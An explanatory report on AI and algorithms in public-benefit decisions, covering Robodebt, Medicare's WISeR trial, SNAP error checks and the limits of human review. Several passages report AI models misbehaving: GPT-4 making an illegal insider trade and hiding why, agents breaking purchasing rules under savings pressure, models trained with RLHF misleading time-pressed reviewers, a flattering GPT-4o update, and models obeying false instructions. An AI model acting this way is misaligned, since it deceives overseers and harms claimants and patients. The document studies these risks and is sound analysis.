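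A few companies supply many of the systems that institutions use. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that 25 US states had awarded the consultancy Deloitte contracts worth at least US$6 billion for public-benefits eligibility systems.

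These figures show how far a vendor's mistake could spread, but not how often its clients make the same one. Each state has its own rules, and its system may contain code that no other state uses. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, claims that Deloitte's system in Texas wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people, but it does not show that the same fault occurred in other states. Market share can also understate how widely a mistake is shared, because models from different companies may reject the same people.

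### What a regulator would have to measure

A regulator could test whether two agencies' systems make the same mistakes by running the same 1,000 real case files through both. Specialists would first establish the right answer to each file under each agency's law. Suppose each system gets 20 files wrong. If the mistakes were independent, both systems would get the same file wrong in an average of 0.4 cases. If they shared ten wrong files, that would be 25 times the expected number and strong evidence that the agencies share a source of error.

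Another language model would be a poor substitute for the specialists. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade answers tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

To find the source of shared errors, the regulator could repeat the test, changing only the model, the vendor's instructions or the data each time. If only correcting the data removes the errors, buying a different model would waste money. The regulator should run each version several times so that it doesn't mistake random variation for an improvement.

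The regulator can't learn from test files how many real people face decisions from several of these systems. To find out, it would have to link decisions about the same person across institutions, with privacy safeguards, and know which model, instructions and data produced each one. The annual workforce reports that US employers send to the federal employment discrimination regulator contain only anonymous totals, so they can't be used to link decisions about one person. Vendors may already have the necessary records. The vendor pymetrics gave each applicant one identification number for all its clients, which made the hiring study possible.

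The regulator should also analyse each type of decision separately. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a gap too small to meet the usual US threshold for investigating discrimination. But the gap between Black applicants and the most successful group met that threshold in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data.

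## Whether capable AI would catch a wrong rule or apply it faster

The Robodebt software could average a year's pay across fortnights, but it could not read a letter explaining that someone had worked only in the holidays. Current language models can read such a letter, compare it with the legislation and draft a request to the employer for payslips. An agency could use them to find a wrong rule before it spread, or instruct them to apply one in kinds of casework that older software could not handle.

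There is little evidence yet on whether capable AI is more likely to catch a wrong rule or to apply it faster. In tests, models have often followed instructions that they had enough information to reject. US health and food programmes already use AI to check cases, but they have published far more about how many cases they flagged or refused than about how often they were wrong to do so.

### The comparison with Robodebt

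| Part of the failure | How capable AI could be safer than a fixed rule | How it could be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | it could gather evidence in every case, so reaching more people would not require weaker checks | agencies could automate decisions that depend on letters, interviews or medical notes |
| Cost | checking payslips could become almost as cheap as averaging | demands, and convincing reasons for them, become cheaper too |
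| Uniformity | it could treat a casual worker differently from someone on a salary | people with the same facts could get different results because they worded their answers differently |
| Detection | it could report that a rule conflicts with the law or the evidence | fluent explanations could make wrong decisions look sound |
| Correction | it could recalculate old cases in bulk | it could repeat the original mistake while doing so |

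Capable AI may make the biggest difference by lowering costs. Gathering payroll records was probably the expensive part of the old Australian process, and a model that could read any payslip would make a proper check much cheaper. But the agency would still need employers to reply, and if it decided 20,000 cases a week, it might have to send them that many requests.

A fixed rule makes it easier to find the cases that need correcting. In 2020 the Australian government could promise to refund or cancel every debt based on averaged income because it could identify those debts. An AI model might misjudge irregular earnings only when people described them in certain ways, and no search of the records would produce a list of those cases. Other institutions using the same model might have the same problem.

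### How a model could expose the averaging error

Mr S, the security guard with irregular shifts, received a false debt after confirming an annual total that was correct. With a model, the department could have asked him whether he earned the same amount every fortnight, then held back the calculation until he sent payslips. It could also have put that question on its website in 2016 without any AI. A model's advantage is that it might produce a useful question that nobody had planned.

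A model would need both the agency's instructions and the statute to find a conflict between them. With both, it could plausibly find the one that the policy official David Mason saw in 2014. But Mason's warning did not stop the scheme, and a warning from software would not have stopped it either unless someone had a duty to act on it.

Even an unreliable checker could reveal an error repeated across many decisions. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of wrong decisions and 10 per cent of correct ones, and an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week. If 5 per cent are wrong, the model flags 2,700 cases, and seven in ten are false alarms. Staff would soon stop reading the flags, as Knight Capital's staff ignored the 97 emails about its trading error. But if a new rule makes half of all decisions wrong, the number of flags rises to 9,000. An agency that counted the flags for each rule would see the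 problem within a week, even if it could not investigate every case.

A model could also re-examine old decisions. If it spent ten minutes on each of the 470,000 averaged debts, and the agency ran 1,000 copies at once, it would finish in just over three days. The lowest official estimate for recalculating an apportioned debt is 7.5 hours. At that rate, 1,000 staff would have needed about two years. But many of those files contained no payslips. The model could quickly sort out the cases that already had enough evidence, but the agency would have to wait for replies on the rest or cancel those debts.

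### Tests with faulty instructions

Models answer many legal questions correctly when asked directly, as the best ones did in the Colombian law test. Catching a wrong instruction is harder, because the model has to check whether the instruction is right while carrying it out.

*BrokenMath* (2025), by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev, tested models on competition mathematics problems altered so that the statement to be proved was false. GPT-5 performed best, but still accepted the false statement 29 per cent of the time. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so this rate may be out of date.

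Shan Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in older models in *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025). They asked five models to write notices telling people to switch from one drug to another for safety reasons, although the two were the same medicine under different names. The models could match the names, yet some complied with every request. The models refused far more often when the instructions allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the facts first. An agency could similarly tell a model to report any conflict between its instructions, the law and the file.

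Benefit rules are also hard to read because many have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests how language models handle such rules by comparing eight models with a module that turns eligibility rules into formal constraints and applies them to structured data. Some of the rules come from British citizenship law. The models receive only a generic instruction, because that is how organisations often use them.

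The formal module is a good standard for judging whether a model has missed an exception. It would not catch a wrong rule like Robodebt's income averaging, because it would apply that rule perfectly if someone had written it into the constraints. An agency therefore needs a second test, in which the model is given wrong instructions.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent, meaning a model that can operate other software, will break EU law while carrying out a harmless request. It compares the commands the agent issues with a checklist based on the legislation. It also measures whether the agent complies more often when it is given the relevant legal text and told to follow it.

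A benefit agency could adapt this test to Robodebt by giving an agent 200 old files, the law as it stood in 2015 and an instruction to average income. The agency would count how many debt demands the agent tried to send and how often it objected. The testers should change the names and the calculation, because the models' training text probably covers Robodebt.

### When the agency's instruction comes first

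Developers design models to give some instructions priority over others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a "chain of command" in which a model obeys the platform first, then the developer and then the user. In a benefit system, the agency would write the higher-ranking instructions and the claimant would usually be the user. A claimant could still supply facts, such as the dates of a job, but could not override the agency's instruction to average.

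Pressure to meet a target may make a model less likely to follow rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents on a company purchasing task in which the rules required a certified supplier but a different choice would save money. The agents sometimes broke the rule, and signals from the organisation could lead them to treat it as one consideration to weigh against others. The paper builds on a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure from a manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid the reason for it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and buying supplies is different from assessing benefits, but a savings target would put similar pressure on an agent.

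One proposed remedy is to design AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines it. The remedy would be easiest to apply where the law is clear, but Robodebt's tribunal members disagreed about whether averaging was lawful. A model that refused to act whenever the law was in doubt could also delay payments that people urgently needed. For debts, it would be safer to pause the demand and send the legal question to someone with the power to stop the rule.

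### Reviewing decisions at machine speed

Many governments rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. Having a reviewer can then make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame to staff. Green proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works.

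Reviewers don't always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. The experiments also used simple predictions, whereas a language model can write a detailed justification.

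Such justifications can mislead people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, the model was no better at the study's reading and programming tasks, but people with limited time became more likely to accept its wrong answers. A caseworker with a few minutes for each file would be in a similar position.

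The time reviewers have for each decision shrinks quickly as volume rises. If 100 reviewers each work 37.5 hours a week and have 20,000 decisions to check in that week, they have about 11 minutes for each. To spend 7.5 hours on each case, the agency would need 4,000 reviewers.

Software companies have already faced this kind of increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

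| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share accepted | 91% | 85% |

By April 2026, output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total output was 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. For every 100 changes before, there were now about 310. People commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, and left about 245 without a comment, up from 61.

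The study found no sudden fall in quality. The acceptance rate fell only slightly, and the share of changes that reversed earlier work stayed about the same. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught many of the mistakes, or the human reviews they replaced had caught few. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undetected defects, serious incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

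The pattern is less consistent in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations. The human review rate stayed at about 80 per cent for changes without detectable AI use. It was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For people running fleets of coding agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. It had been about 50 per cent for the same category before such agents existed, so not all of the difference came from AI.

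These studies suggest that if an agency's decisions multiply faster than its reviewers, people will examine a smaller share of them, and more of the remaining reviews may be quick approvals. The studies can't show how many benefit decisions would be wrong. A low reversal rate is even weaker evidence of quality in casework than in software. Faulty code may crash or fail a test, and the company that wrote it has a reason to fix it. But a false debt produces no error message, and the person who receives it may pay without objecting.

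### Withdrawing a model and undoing its decisions

A developer can withdraw a faulty model within days, whereas Robodebt's averaging rule lasted more than four years. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and small user trials had gone well before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Like the agencies that piloted Robodebt and the Child Benefit checks, OpenAI relied on results that did not measure the fault.

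The recovery was fast because users could see the flattery and posted examples online within hours, and because OpenAI had a better version to restore. A benefit agency may lack these advantages. If the fault lies in the agency's instructions, going back to an earlier model won't fix it. And if the agency has dismissed the staff who used to decide cases, it may have no working process to return to. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency, in which governments that give up their own expertise find it harder to take a task back from AI.

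A system making 20,000 decisions a week would issue more than 11,000 in four days. Restoring the old model would not refund any debts or reopen any refused claims. To find the people affected, the agency would need a record of the model version and instructions used for each decision.

### AI reviews in Medicare

In January 2026 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Doctors had rarely needed advance approval for treatment under traditional Medicare, unlike under Medicare's private plans. In the trial states, they now have to request approval for 13 types of service or risk a review before Medicare pays them. Six private companies use AI to help assess the requests, and CMS requires a qualified clinician to review every refusal.

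CMS had reasons to look closely at these services. The health research group KFF found that average spending per use of skin substitutes, a wound treatment, rose from about US$2,300 in 2019 to US$21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

The best evidence about the trial comes from official records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer, although companies were supposed to reply within 72 hours.

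CMS found some of these problems itself. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from early 2026 in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. CMS told Virtix Health that its pattern of refusals raised questions. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start for most of the problems.

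Neither the refusals nor the letters show how many patients wrongly lost treatment. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be partly justified. A Washington Post analysis, which EFF cited in its lawsuit and which is reported by AASM, a sleep medicine association, found that 62 per cent of requests in Texas gained approval at first and 84 per cent after human review. On those figures, 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first later succeeded, though some may have failed at first because of missing paperwork.

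The role of AI in the refusals is also unclear. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the trial. If so, people made the refusals, but they may still have relied on how the software sorted the cases.

Accounts of harm come mainly from patients and doctors. Doctors in Washington state describe patients waiting in pain and staff spending more time on appeals (Fu, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). Hanson reports that, in a survey of 16 hospitals there, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. This is good evidence of delay, but it is too narrow to estimate the harm across all six states.

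The companies earn a percentage of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. If a company earned US$500 for each of 100 wrongful refusals and ten patients won their appeals, it would keep US$45,000. EFF found that poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, so even the largest deduction would leave US$40,500. Paying the companies for each correct review, whether they approved or refused the request, would remove this incentive.

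Innovaccer, in Ohio, warned CMS before the launch that it had not fully tested its system and would approve every request until the system was ready. This was a safer approach to unfinished software because it would not deny anyone care, though it could cost Medicare money. Delays still occurred because the company's online portal also opened late.

Congress had left the trial running as of November 2026. CMS could measure the trial's accuracy by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, as federal auditors did with 250 refusals by private Medicare insurers.

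### AI checks on food assistance

US states are adopting AI for food assistance because mistakes will soon cost them much more. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million people buy food, and the federal government now pays for all the benefits. From October 2027, most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Their share could reach 15 per cent. The national error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.6 per cent in the 2025 financial year. Experts consider most of these errors unintentional, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

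Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89 per cent, and *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) puts the possible annual cost to the state at about US$300 million. The state's MiCARA system combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes before staff approve a case. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports an official's statement that the system carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified US$150,000 in potential payment errors, which is less than US$9 a review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the system flags a correct case, so outsiders can't tell how much staff time these mistaken flags waste or how many families they delay.

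State officials say an eligibility specialist makes every decision. This is a real difference from MiDAS, but the specialist needs time and evidence to reject a mistaken flag. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence that the system works, especially on complicated applications and those from people writing in a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but the group has not shown that MiCARA wrongly stopped anyone's benefits.

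Nevada uses software that scores existing cases by their risk of error. Its supplier, SAS (2026), says caseworkers used it to find US$130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. A state official hopes that the software and a continuous check on incomes will together cut the error rate by up to two percentage points. Nevada says the software has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays, but has not published an independent audit.

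The way the federal government measures errors could encourage states to refuse too many people. As Blake notes, the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refused. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households the same amount of food assistance, and 100 of them are ineligible, for an error rate of 10 per cent. Stricter checks then remove 50 of the ineligible households and 110 eligible ones. The state now pays 840 households, 50 of them wrongly, so its error rate is just under 6 per cent and it avoids the new charge, even though it cut off more than twice as many eligible households as ineligible ones.

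A state should therefore check wrongful refusals as closely as wrongful payments. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying new systems in small counties first and watching for a sharp drop in the number of people who qualify. A drop could also mean the system had found real mistakes, so staff would need to re-examine a random sample of the refused households before expanding the system.
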